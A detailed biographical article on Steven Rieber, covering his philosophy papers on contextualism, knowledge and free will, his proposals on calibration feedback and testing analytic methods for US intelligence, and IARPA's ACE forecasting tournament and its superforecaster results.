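# Steven Rieber: from academic philosophy to IARPA forecasting programs

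## Philosopher at Princeton and Georgia State University

Steven Rieber is an American philosopher who became a program manager at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He holds a Ph.D. in philosophy from Princeton University and was a professor at Georgia State University. He then worked in government, first on the training and methods of intelligence analysts and later on research into forecasting and reasoning.

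His philosophical papers date from 1992 to 2006. According to the Belfer Center's *Intelligence Seminar* notice for his November 2014 talk at Harvard, he worked in government first as a scholar-in-residence at the CIA's Kent School for Intelligence Analysis, then in a group on analytic standards in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and then at IARPA, where he was managing a forecasting program called ACE. In March 2017, Federal News Network's *Dr. Steve Rieber* introduced him as the head of CREATE, a program on human reasoning. In December 2020, IARPA's *Our Program Managers* listed him with a program called MOSAIC, and DefenseScoop later interviewed him about REASON, a program for software that comments on analysts' draft reports.

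The intelligence community is the group of US government agencies that collect and analyze intelligence. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, counts 18 of them in the Statecraft interview *How to Predict the Future*. ODNI coordinates these agencies and houses IARPA. Like DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, IARPA pays outside researchers to work on projects that would matter a great deal if they succeeded but may well fail. Matheny says a suitable project has between a 5 and 50 percent chance of success.

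A program manager proposes a program and defends it before reviewers, which Matheny likens to a mix of dissertation defense and venture capital pitch. According to IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM*, the manager then sets the goals, test criteria and milestones, and handles the money and contracts. Competing outside teams, not the manager, do the research and produce the findings. Separate evaluation teams, typically from federally funded research centers, measure the research teams' performance, and those that fall short can lose their funding. Managers serve terms of about three to five years, so a program can pass from one manager to another. Rieber has stayed longer than the usual term, since six years separate the Harvard talk from the 2020 staff list.

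### Papers on language, identity and causation

Rieber's public biography doesn't give the year of his doctorate, his rank at Georgia State or the dates he taught. *Free Will and Contextualism* (Rieber, 2006) lists the university's philosophy department as his address.

Rieber's earliest paper listed on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, is a five-page piece from 1992 on how someone can understand two synonyms without knowing that they mean the same thing. In 1997 he wrote about conventional implicature, the meaning that a word such as "but" adds to a sentence without affecting whether it is true. He treated these added meanings as tacit performatives, unspoken counterparts of utterances like "I promise," in which a speaker does something by saying so. *The concept of personal identity* (Rieber, 1998) is about what makes someone the same person over time.

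In *Causation as Property Acquisition*, Rieber (2002) proposed that the central concept of direct causation reduces to the acquisition of a property. Most theories of this kind describe causation in physical terms, such as the transfer of a conserved quantity, but Rieber addressed the everyday concept. He argued that his analysis fits ordinary causal judgments, explains why causation has a direction, and shows why the idea of an effect preceding its cause is so troublesome.

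Rieber used conceptual analysis in his work on both knowledge and free will. In this method, a philosopher looks for the necessary and sufficient conditions for an ordinary concept to apply, and tests them against what competent speakers would say about particular cases.

### Knowledge and contrast

*Skepticism and Contrastive Explanation*, which Rieber published in the journal *Noûs* in 1998, concerns an old puzzle about three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. The first is that a woman looking at her hands knows that she has them. The second is that if she does not know that she is not a bodiless brain in a vat, fed with artificial experiences, then she does not know that she has hands. The third is that she cannot know that she is not such a brain, since its experiences would be exactly like hers.

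Contextualists answer that "know" works somewhat like "here," a word whose meaning depends on where the speaker is. In everyday talk the standards for knowing are low, so "she knows that she has hands" is true. The same sentence becomes false once speakers start thinking about brains in vats, because the standards rise. The conflicting claims are never all true in the same context.

Rieber offered a reason why "know" should work this way, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* explains. On his analysis, a person knows something if and only if the fact itself explains why she believes it. Whether one thing explains another depends on an implied contrast. For example, only people with syphilis develop paresis, but most people with syphilis never do. Suppose Smith has both. His syphilis explains why he developed paresis when Jones, who never had syphilis,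 did not, but it doesn't explain why he developed paresis when Brown, who also had syphilis, did not.

The same applies to the woman's belief about her hands. Having hands explains why she believes she has them rather than that she has none. It does not explain why she believes this rather than that she is a handless brain in a vat, because her evidence fits both. So she knows that she has hands in the first context but not in the second.

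Neta (2002), in *S Knows That P*, praised Rieber's account. Philosophers already accepted that explanation depends on context, so the account has support apart from its usefulness against the skeptic. It also avoids the Gettier problem, that a well-supported belief can be true only by luck, because something that is not a fact cannot explain anyone's belief. Neta still thought the analysis failed as it stood, for two reasons.

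Mathematics is one difficult case for the analysis, because it is hard to see how the fact that 5 + 7 = 12 could explain why anyone believes it. Rieber replied that the fact might explain the belief, and that the analysis's success in other cases is a reason to think it does.

The other is a story about Newton. An apple hits him on the head, and a peculiar brain lesion turns the blow into a correct belief about how fast objects fall, as it would have done whatever the rate. Newton does not know the rate, although the fact that objects fall at that rate seems to explain his belief. Rieber answered that this explanation leaves out its most important part, the lesion. Neta then changed the story so that the blow also makes Newton believe that he has a lesion. Newton's belief now includes the missing part and the facts explain it, but he still does not know how fast objects fall. This is a serious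 counterexample, because Neta could add any further cause that Rieber might point to into the belief as well. Neta proposed replacing explanation with evidence, so that to know something is to believe it reasonably, based on evidence that one could not have if it were false.

### "Free Will and Contextualism"

The 2006 paper applies the contextualist strategy to free will. Rieber begins with Emma, who raises her hand in ordinary circumstances, and compares her case with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which Tom looks at a zebra in a zoo.

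| | Free will | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday judgment | Emma raised her hand freely. | Tom knows that the animal is a zebra. |
| Condition | If the causes of her raising it go back to something other than Emma, she did not raise it freely. | Unless Tom knows that it is not a cleverly disguised mule, he does not know that it is a zebra. |
| Condition not met | The causes do go back to something other than Emma. | Tom does not know that it is not a cleverly disguised mule. |

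Each traditional position on free will involves rejecting one of the three claims about Emma. Hard determinists, who think that determinism is true and rules out freedom, say that she did not act freely, which most people cannot believe. Compatibilists, who think that an act can be both free and determined, deny the condition. They therefore have to say that her act was free but came from causes outside her, which sounds self-contradictory to Rieber. Libertarians about free will deny that the causes go back beyond Emma, and then struggle to say what an action without such causes would be. A contextualist can accept that each claim is true in some context, as long as all three are never true in the same context.

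Two other philosophers had already presented analyses of this kind. David Lewis proposed in 1996 that a person knows something when her evidence eliminates every possibility of error except those the speakers are properly ignoring. In 2001 John Hawthorne sketched, but did not endorse, a similar analysis of freedom, on which a person acts freely only if nothing beyond her control causally explains the act, except things the speakers are properly ignoring. Once someone mentions a remote cause, the speakers are no longer ignoring it, and the act no longer counts as free.

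Rieber objected that the only reason to accept this sensitivity to context is that it solves the puzzle. He had made the same objection to Lewis in 1998, when he appealed instead to the dependence of explanation on contrast. For free will he needed another ordinary expression that shifts with context, and he chose "the original cause." On his analysis, to say that someone did something freely is to say that she caused it and in so doing was its original cause.

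This does not require an uncaused act of will. Suppose a homeowner says that a forest fire destroyed her house, and a neighbor who knows how the fire started tells her that the original cause was lightning. That is true, and neither of them supposes that the lightning had no cause. Then somebody remarks that the lightning came from cold, dry air meeting warm, moist air, so lightning was not the original cause. This also sounds true, though the facts about the fire have not changed, only which causes the speakers have in mind.

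Rieber drew two rules from such examples. The first is that once speakers have in mind a cause of B earlier than A, they can truly deny that A was B's original cause. The second, which follows from it, is that a conditional of the form "if B's causes go back to something other than A, then A was not the original cause of B" is true whenever anyone utters or considers it, because its first half brings the earlier causes to mind.

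Emma's case works like the fire. In ordinary conversation, Emma was the original cause of her raising her hand, so she raised it freely. Anyone who considers the condition in the table has started thinking about what came before her. In that context the condition is true, and if determinism is also true, "Emma raised her hand freely" is false. The sentence is true again once the conversation moves on.

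The analysis gives the right answers in other cases too. If Jim hands over his wallet at gunpoint, the original cause is the robber's demand, so Jim did not act freely. In Harry Frankfurt's cases, a controller stands ready to force someone's decision but never has to. The person could not have done otherwise, but she is free on Rieber's analysis because she is still the original cause of what she does. Rieber also noted that philosophers on both sides of the debate find it at least intuitive that a free agent must be the source of her actions. His new claim was that what counts as the source depends on context.

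Jim's case poses some difficulty, though, because a speaker who somehow ignored the gun might call Jim the original cause, and the analysis would then make it true that he acted freely. Rieber answered that calling something the original cause implies a contrast, so one can always ask "original compared to what?" Emma can be contrasted with people whom a drug or another agent forces to act, but he thought no contrast was available for Jim. Yet it seems that a speaker who has overlooked the gun could draw the same contrast for Jim as for Emma. Rieber's analysis then faces the question he had pressed against Hawthorne, of which causes a speaker may properly ignore.

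Rieber left open how moral responsibility relates to freedom. Responsibility might depend on context, as freedom does. It might require an act to be free in every context, which determinism would rule out. Or it might depend on something else, such as whether a choice agrees with the person's desires about which desires to have.

### The hard determinist and later critics

A hard determinist can accept everything Rieber observes about how people's judgments shift and still reject his explanation. On this view, people who start to think about remote causes change their minds in light of relevant evidence, and the everyday judgment that Emma acted freely was false because it overlooked the causes that came before her.

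Rieber replies separately to two versions of the objection. In one, the determinist holds that "the original cause" always means the absolutely first cause, and that speakers mean exactly that. Rieber argues that nearly every use of the phrase would then be false, as a moment's thought would show, and it would be a mystery why people keep using it. He cites examples from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Tocqueville and BBC News.

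The determinist may say instead that such sentences are literally false but convey something true, for instance that lightning was the most relevant of the earlier causes. Rieber granted that this would explain how people talk, but objected that it complicates the theory. He added that contextualism would still be right about what people mean when they call an act free. The first objection is weak, because philosophers of language have other uses for the distinction between what a sentence literally means and what a speaker conveys with it. Rieber relies on a similar idea when he explains why "the original cause of Emma's raising her hand was Emma" sounds odd. His second point is compatible with much of the determinist's position, since the literal claim that Emma acted freely would still be false.

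In *Non-Relativist Contextualism about Free Will* (2010), Willaschek called Rieber's central idea very promising but argued that it fails because of three objections Richard Feldman had raised against Hawthorne. The first is that the same act would be free in one conversation and unfree in another, which most people would regard as a contradiction. Rieber had anticipated a similar objection. He conceded that it is counterintuitive for Emma's freedom to depend partly on the people discussing her, but said he would be satisfied if contextualism proved no less credible than its rivals.

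Feldman next objects that the incompatibilist, who denies that a determined act can be free, wins every philosophical argument by default, because a discussion of determinism always involves the remote causes of an act. Rieber's theory does have this consequence. It defends what people say about freedom outside such discussions, but it does not help a compatibilist win the argument itself.

The last objection is the most serious for the analysis as Rieber stated it. Small children are often the original causes of what they do, in Rieber's sense, yet people hesitate to say that children have free will. So being the original cause is at most a necessary condition for free will, but Rieber had offered it as a full analysis.

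Willaschek kept the idea of an original cause and added the missing condition that the person must be able to form a considered judgment about what to do and act on it. He also defined contexts by stable social practices, such as holding people responsible or giving scientific explanations. In his account, only the practice of attributing responsibility bears on whether someone is an original cause in the way free will requires, so a passing remark about remote causes cannot make Emma's free act unfree.

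## From philosophy to methods for intelligence analysts, 2001 to 2014

In DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips to improve intel*, Rieber recalled that the attacks of September 11, 2001 led him to leave university teaching and help the intelligence community improve its analytic methods. Analysts are government employees who draw conclusions from intelligence and write reports for decision-makers. Rieber has worked closely with many analysts but has never been one.

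By December 2005 he was a scholar-in-residence at the CIA's Kent Center for Analytic Tradecraft, according to his author note in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, volume 49, number 4 (2005). The Kent Center belonged to the Sherman Kent School, where the CIA trains its analysts, so the two names in his biographies refer to the same post. The Georgia State address on his 2006 paper may mean the two jobs overlapped, or the address may have been out of date when the paper appeared.

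He then moved to ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards group (AIS). In *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, a 2026 history of analytic reform, Marchio lists Rieber among his former AIS colleagues. Marchio joined the group in August 2006. Rieber had left for IARPA by the time he spoke at Harvard in 2014.

### Calibration and feedback

In 2004 Rieber published "Intelligence Analysis and Judgmental Calibration" in a journal for intelligence scholars and practitioners. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. Suppose an analyst gives each of fifty events an 80 percent chance. If she is well calibrated, about forty will happen. If only thirty happen, or 60 percent, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

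To detect this, the analyst has to collect her forecasts and compare the stated probabilities with the results. A single forecast is not enough. When one of the fifty events fails to happen, she has no reason to think that 80 percent was the wrong figure, because one in five such events should fail to happen.

According to *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (Lahneman 2006), Rieber's proposals rest on the difference between outcome feedback and calibration feedback. Outcome feedback shows a person whether each predicted event happened, while calibration feedback shows how well her probabilities have matched her record. Rieber cited evidence that experts in international affairs, including intelligence analysts, are poor at judging probabilities. Medical experts are equally poor at it even though they get rapid feedback on outcomes, so he concluded that outcome feedback is not enough.

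He proposed that the intelligence community test calibration feedback as a training technique and give analysts regular reports on their calibration at work. He also suggested that it might help analysts to think in frequencies, for instance by asking how many of a hundred governments in a similar position would fall within a year. It might also help them to look for reasons why their judgments could be wrong and for other hypotheses that fit the evidence.

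Analysts rarely get feedback of this kind, partly because many of them object to being scored on accuracy. A paper from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, collects their objections. One is that reviewers should judge the reasoning instead, because good analysis can still produce a wrong forecast and bad analysis a right one. That objection holds for any single forecast but is much weaker for fifty, since luck tends to even out.

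Vague language is another obstacle, because nobody can say whether an analyst was overconfident if she wrote only that an event was "likely." Rieber took up this problem in a conference paper based partly on a study of Kent School analysts. *To Kent And Beyond* (2008), a post on the intelligence blog Sources and Methods, describes the study, in which analysts gave a range of probabilities for each of several common expressions. They clearly separated "highly likely" from "highly unlikely," but "probably" and "likely" were hard to tell apart, and the analysts agreed only roughly on what the words meant.

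Later research supports Rieber's proposal only in part. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), review several studies in which performance feedback improved calibration. They also cite an experiment in which outcome feedback alone worked as well as outcome and performance feedback together. Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who all learn their results promptly, are very well calibrated.

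Kelly and Mandel then tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course took three to four hours and combined both kinds of feedback with exercises such as assuming one's answer is wrong and explaining why. Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about city populations. In one task they gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the true figure, and in the other they judged a statement true or false and said how confident they were.

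The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and better afterwards. But they were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the training had made analysts less confident in general rather than better at knowing when they were right.

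This matters for intelligence work because an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts, which Kelly and Mandel also cite, found that they were underconfident. A course that teaches caution could make such forecasts worse. The reports Rieber wanted would avoid part of this problem by showing each analyst which way she erred on her own subject. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, cited Rieber's article when he noted that analysts who bet on events in a classified prediction market get feedback they can use in this way.

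### The proposal for a national institute

In December 2005 Rieber extended his demand for evidence to intelligence analysis as a whole, in a paper with Neil Thomason, who taught history and philosophy of science at the University of Melbourne. The Senate intelligence committee had reported on the failure of US intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction in July 2004, and a presidential commission had done so in March 2005. The proposed remedies included a center for analyzing publicly available information, "mission managers" for particular intelligence problems, and devil's advocates, who argue against the prevailing view.

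Rieber and Thomason (2005), in *Creation of a National Institute for Analytic Methods*, accepted that such proposals were plausible and came from people with long experience. Their objection was that experienced people are often wrong about which methods work, and they took their examples from other fields:

- Doctors gave steroids to head-injury patients for decades because steroids reduce swelling. A study of about 10,000 patients then found that the treatment apparently increased deaths.
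- Most police departments showed witnesses six photographs at once. In a series of experiments, witnesses identified suspects more accurately when they saw the photographs one at a time.
- DARE, the most popular drug education program in American schools, had no significant effect on students' use of cigarettes, alcohol or drugs in two randomized trials with nearly 9,000 students.
- Baseball scouts trusted their eyes and batting averages. On-base percentage, which also counts walks, turned out to predict scoring considerably better.

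These cases show that a whole profession can be wrong about its own methods for years. They don't show how often this happens, because Rieber and Thomason chose cases in which the experts had failed. Their argument doesn't depend on how often it happens, though. If experts are sometimes badly wrong and cannot tell when, an agency has a reason to test a method before it trains thousands of people to use it.

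Their example from intelligence was devil's advocacy. The Senate committee, the presidential commission and the 2004 intelligence reform act recommended no specific analytic techniques except devil's advocacy and the use of "red teams," which build and defend an alternative interpretation. None of the three mentioned the existing research, which has mixed results. In one experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for their original position but no new ones for other positions.

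Rieber and Thomason also drew on *Groupthink*, in which the psychologist Irving Janis discussed the use of devil's advocates in Lyndon Johnson's administration. Janis quoted a warning by the political scientist Alexander George that an official dissenter may leave a group with the comfortable feeling that it has considered every side. Officials may then mainly learn to look careful. Rieber and Thomason concluded that devil's advocacy might protect the agencies from criticism without improving their judgments. They left open whether it sometimes works, but said that nobody could rule out harm without more research.

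Other methods had better evidence. Averaging several people's forecasts usually made them more accurate, as did consulting a statistical model. Argument mapping, which diagrams an argument's structure, improved critical thinking. In role-playing studies, people who acted out a conflict predicted its course much better than people who relied on their own judgment or on game theory. But almost none of these studies had involved analysts working on intelligence problems.

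Rieber and Thomason therefore proposed a sequence of tests. Researchers would try a method on university students, refine it with contractors who held security clearances (some of them former analysts), and only then test it with working analysts. They would also study how to teach a method and how to get analysts to use it, because even an excellent technique is worthless if no one uses it outside the laboratory. Finally, they would study how policymakers understand what they read, including whether analysts should express probabilities in words, numbers or both.

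Rieber and Thomason proposed that a National Institute for Analytic Methods do this work. They modeled it on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which does its own medical research and funds more at universities and hospitals. The institute would work closely with the intelligence agencies but independently of them. Leading scientists would help run it, to keep the research rigorous and give it enough prestige to overcome bureaucratic resistance. They suggested an eventual budget of 1 to 2 percent of NIH's.

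The comparison with medicine is imperfect because researchers have no measure of good intelligence analysis as simple as counting deaths in a medical trial. Forecast accuracy can serve as a measure if the forecasts are precise enough to score. An explanation of a foreign leader's motives is much harder to check, and an accurate warning may lead a government to prevent the event it describes.

The intelligence community did not take on the role that Rieber and Thomason had in mind. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran whose book on the psychology of analysis they quoted at the start of their article, noted in 2009 that no part of the community had the authority or resources to test analytic techniques systematically. Artner, Girven and Bruce found little change in their study for the research organization RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*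 (2016). Managers, analysts and methods specialists told them in 2014 that no agency routinely measured how the techniques affected its work.

IARPA later did part of the job by funding research on judgment and forecasting. But in 2019 Mandel wrote of a "yawning gap" between the results of IARPA's programs and the way analysts worked, and said the agencies rarely gave researchers a chance to compare methods.

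In *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended against using a single approach for every problem and called it essential that analysts know which technique suits which task. In the chapter on learning and evaluation, it also stressed, as Rieber had in 2004, that feedback is central to teaching people how much confidence to place in their judgments.

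### Training and standards at ODNI

The group Rieber joined at ODNI grew out of the same 2004 reform act. Fingar, ODNI's first head of analysis, from 2005 to 2008, attributes the act to the September 11 attacks and the war in Iraq in *From Mandate to Results*. AIS helped develop and apply the standards for good analysis that the act required. These include describing the quality of sources, separating assumptions from judgments and arguing logically.

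According to Marchio, two other members of AIS, Richard Immerman and Douglas Garthoff, worked on the directives that set out the community's new rules. According to the Belfer Center biography, Rieber was responsible for analytic tools, training and metrics, and developed Analysis 101, the first course to train new analysts from across the intelligence community together. He also led the development of a standardized test of critical thinking in intelligence analysis.

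The test fits the argument he had made with Thomason, since an agency that can measure reasoning can check whether a course improves it. But a good score would not establish that an analyst's conclusions are more often true. To establish that, the agency would have to separately compare the conclusions with events.

Opinions differ on how much ODNI's reforms achieved. Reviewers at ODNI and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) graded samples of finished reports against the new standards, and *A Cultural Evolution*, an article on the reforms at DIA, reports steady improvement on most of the standards. But in a 2015 article, John Gentry expressed doubts about ODNI's effect on analysis. Mattis (2016), in *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, complained that the drive for better methods had become an industry living off the intelligence services.

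The grades record only whether analysts followed the standards. Artner and colleagues point out that the reviewers did not try to assess whether the analysis was accurate. Analysts who know the criteria may also learn to write reports that meet them without reasoning any better.

### Structured analytic techniques

Rieber also helped analysts use structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to expose an analyst's assumptions, evidence and alternatives. These include devil's advocacy and the key assumptions check, in which analysts write down what they are taking for granted and ask what would follow if it were false. Other techniques produce alternative scenarios or lists of signs to watch for as a situation develops.

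Analysis of competing hypotheses is among the most widely used methods for intelligence analysts. Analysts list all the plausible explanations, compare each piece of evidence with every explanation, and look above all for evidence against one. Suppose a country is massing troops on its border, either for an exercise or for an invasion. The troop movements fit both explanations, so they do little to show which is correct. A shipment of blood supplies to field hospitals would matter more, because it is harder to reconcile with an exercise. The procedure should counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs.

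The case for these techniques rests largely on their design. Psychologists have identified common errors in reasoning, and each technique has steps that ought to prevent some of them. Experiments have given less encouraging results:

| Study | Technique | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Military Intelligence College, 2000 | Structured hypothesis testing | Much better accuracy in one of two experiments, little effect in the other |
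| MITRE, 2004 | Analysis of competing hypotheses | Less confirmation bias, but only among people without a professional intelligence background |
| Philip Tetlock, 2005 | Scenarios | Less accurate predictions in two experiments |

Artner and colleagues review these studies and caution that none fully reproduced analysts' working conditions. The MITRE experiment, for instance, tested individuals, whereas analysts often apply the technique in groups. Defenders of scenarios say that agencies use them to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict which one will occur.

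A later experiment also cast doubt on the value of analysis of competing hypotheses. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the technique with others from the same cohort who had not. Statistical methods showed more promise. The researchers adjusted the analysts' probabilities to obey the rules of probability, then combined the judgments of several people.

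Artner and colleagues instead read finished intelligence reports. Six of 29 CIA assessments from July 2014 explicitly used structured techniques. So did four of 14 products from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole community, and eight of 20 CIA and DIA papers from 2013. The reports that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes. In the others, analysts tended to assume that current trends would continue.

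This is modest evidence in favor of the techniques. Many of the reports that used them contained alternative scenarios, and a report with scenarios naturally covers more outcomes than one without. The reviewers did not check which reports proved right, and they said their sample was too small for general conclusions. They also found that several reports without structured techniques were excellent.

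Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts think the techniques take too long, especially when a report is due quickly. Advocates reply that spending time early can save work later, when editors and other agencies review the draft.

While at ODNI, Rieber had heard the same complaint from analysts and had seen for himself that both the training and the techniques took a lot of time and effort from busy people with important work. He told DefenseScoop that he went to IARPA to work with scientists on methods that would require much less time and effort from analysts.

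## Managing the ACE forecasting tournament and later IARPA programs

Rieber joined IARPA as a program manager in 2014, according to a biography in The Sociable's *IARPA wants AI to ‘identify crucial overlooked info, automatically generate comments’*. He took over ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation), which others had designed to improve intelligence forecasts by combining the judgments of many people. Matheny (2010), who managed the program at the time, presented the plan to prospective research teams in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* in May 2010.

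Rieber managed ACE for IARPA only in its final stage, though Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* describes him simply as having managed it. The forecasting ran from September 2011 to 2015, and Rieber was in charge by November 2014, during the last of four yearly tournaments. By then only one of the five original teams was left, and it had already published its best-known experiments.

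### How the tournament worked

Each of the five teams recruited its own volunteers and chose its own methods. Some concentrated on algorithms for combining forecasts, others on collecting forecasts or training forecasters. IARPA set about 100 questions a year on political, economic and social events, all with answers that could be checked by a fixed date. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012.

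According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a government case study that lists Rieber as its contact, the teams sent their forecasts every day to an independent evaluator, who later compared them with what happened. The teams competed with one another and with a control group, whose forecast was the simple average of its members' judgments. Four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough volunteers, because forecasting took about an hour a week. The differences between the teams' results therefore partly reflect how well they recruited.

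The evaluator used the Brier score, a measure of error first developed for weather forecasts. For a question with two possible outcomes, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and the truth for each outcome. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance to an event that happens, her score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. Forecasters can expect the best score if they report the probabilities they really believe.

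The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, weighted its forecasts rather than submitting a simple average. According to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, its best algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate or had put in more effort. It then usually moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent, a step known as sharpening or extremizing.

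Sharpening works on odds. Suppose the weighted forecast is 70 percent, which is odds of 7 to 3. The algorithm raises the odds to a power estimated from data. With a power of 2.5, for instance, they become about 8.3 to 1, or just over 89 percent. The Brier scores are then:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 89 percent | 0.02 | 1.59 |

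Sharpening improves the score by about 0.16 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.61 if it does not. It therefore helps on average only if events the crowd puts at 70 percent happen more than about 80 percent of the time.

This is possible because forecasters may have different evidence. If several people each have a different reason to think an event 70 percent likely, someone who knew all the reasons should be more confident than any of them, but the average of their forecasts is still 70 percent. But if they have all read the same news reports, sharpening makes the forecast overconfident. The right power depends on the crowd and the questions, and one that worked on past questions may fail on new ones. Weighting people by their past accuracy carries a similar risk, because it helps only if that accuracy came from skill and not luck.

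### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers its first two years, which included 199 questions. The first year began with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They were mostly American and 83 percent male. Those who met a minimum level of participation received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy.

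The team randomly assigned people to different conditions to test which methods improved forecasts. Some received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from different sources, and watch for overconfidence. Some participants worked alone, some worked alone but could see other people's forecasts, and some discussed the questions in online teams. For the second year, the researchers put the first year's 60 best forecasters into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

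These were the average Brier scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

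Teamwork helped throughout. Training had a smaller effect, which appeared within teams only in the middle period. Still, the lesson took only 45 minutes and improved forecasts for months. Both effects remained when the researchers accounted for some people forecasting later or updating more often.

Mellers and colleagues argue that these results refute the view that forecasters should work independently so that their errors cancel out. But the scores average the accuracy of individuals, while the argument for independence is about the accuracy of the combined forecast. Working in teams could make each member more accurate but also give the members more errors in common.

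The superforecasters' results are evidence that forecasting involves skill. If the top 2 percent had just been lucky in the first year, they should have fallen back toward the average in the second, but they did not. It is harder to determine how much of their advantage came from skill, because the researchers had not chosen them at random. The superforecasters also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and could learn from one another.

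Rieber told Popular Science that he had not expected superforecasters to emerge and didn't think anyone had. He attributed their success partly to "active open-minded thinking," the habit of looking for objections and counterexamples to one's own opinions. The team's data support this explanation, since better forecasters scored higher on a test of this habit. They also scored higher on intelligence tests and knew more about politics, but the best single behavioral predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts.

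ACE also let its volunteers see their Brier scores, which was close to the feedback Rieber had proposed for analysts in 2004. Overall, their probabilities matched how often events occurred well, except when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100 percent made early in a question's forecasting period were right only about 70 percent of the time. The experiments did not isolate the effect of feedback, so they don't show how much it contributed to the volunteers' accuracy.

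Some of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were also badly wrong. In September 2011 it asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, roughly how often such events had occurred in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The Brier score heavily penalizes people who grow more confident before a surprise, and trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

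### Rieber's claim of a 50 percent improvement

Good Judgment Inc, which grew out of the project, sells forecasts, consulting and training. It quotes Rieber, as an IARPA program manager, saying that the team "beat the control group by more than 50%" and that this is the largest improvement in human forecasting accuracy in the literature. Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season* preserves a copy of the company's page, where the quotation is undated.

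Rieber was comparing the team's combined forecasts with the simple average of the control group's forecasts. The percentage is the reduction in Brier score, so a 50 percent improvement on a control group score of 0.30 would be a score of 0.15. It does not mean the team was right 50 percent more often or beat intelligence analysts by that margin.

Other accounts support the figure. In the government case study, the team's advantage is about 70 percent, above the program's target of 50 percent, and in 2019 Mellers and colleagues put it at "as much as 60%." The accounts may differ because they cover different years or algorithms. All the accounts come from people involved in ACE, but an independent evaluator scored the forecasts. Rieber's second sentence is harder to assess, because the size of an improvement depends on the questions and on how good the control group is.

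The company uses the quotation on a page about superforecasters, but Rieber was talking about the whole team. The team's result came from training, teamwork and algorithms as well as from its best forecasters.

The company also claims, in the white paper *Superforecasters* (Karvetski 2021), that superforecasters were over 30 percent more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Oliver objects, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the analysis behind this figure covered thousands of ordinary Good Judgment forecasters along with a few dozen superforecasters. If so, the result is evidence for the team's whole method and does not show how well superforecasters did by themselves.

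Karvetski also compared superforecasters with members of the public on 108 questions asked over six years. When he matched forecasts made on the same question on the same day, the superforecasters' average error was 36 percent lower. When he combined the forecasts within each group, the gap fell to 25 percent, because averaging helped the public more. The superforecasters stayed ahead after ACE ended, but they had far more practice on the questions, since each had answered about 25 of them and members of the public had each answered fewer than three.

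### What the intelligence agencies did with crowd forecasts

In 2010 IARPA and AIS, Rieber's former group at ODNI, started a prediction market on the intelligence community's classified network, where analysts could buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 60 cents would imply about a 60 percent chance of a test. Analysts traded with points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

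*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on the prediction market. One official interviewed for the paper estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports during its lifetime. The National Intelligence Council managed the market for a time, then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running an established system was not a research agency's job. Funding ended in 2020.

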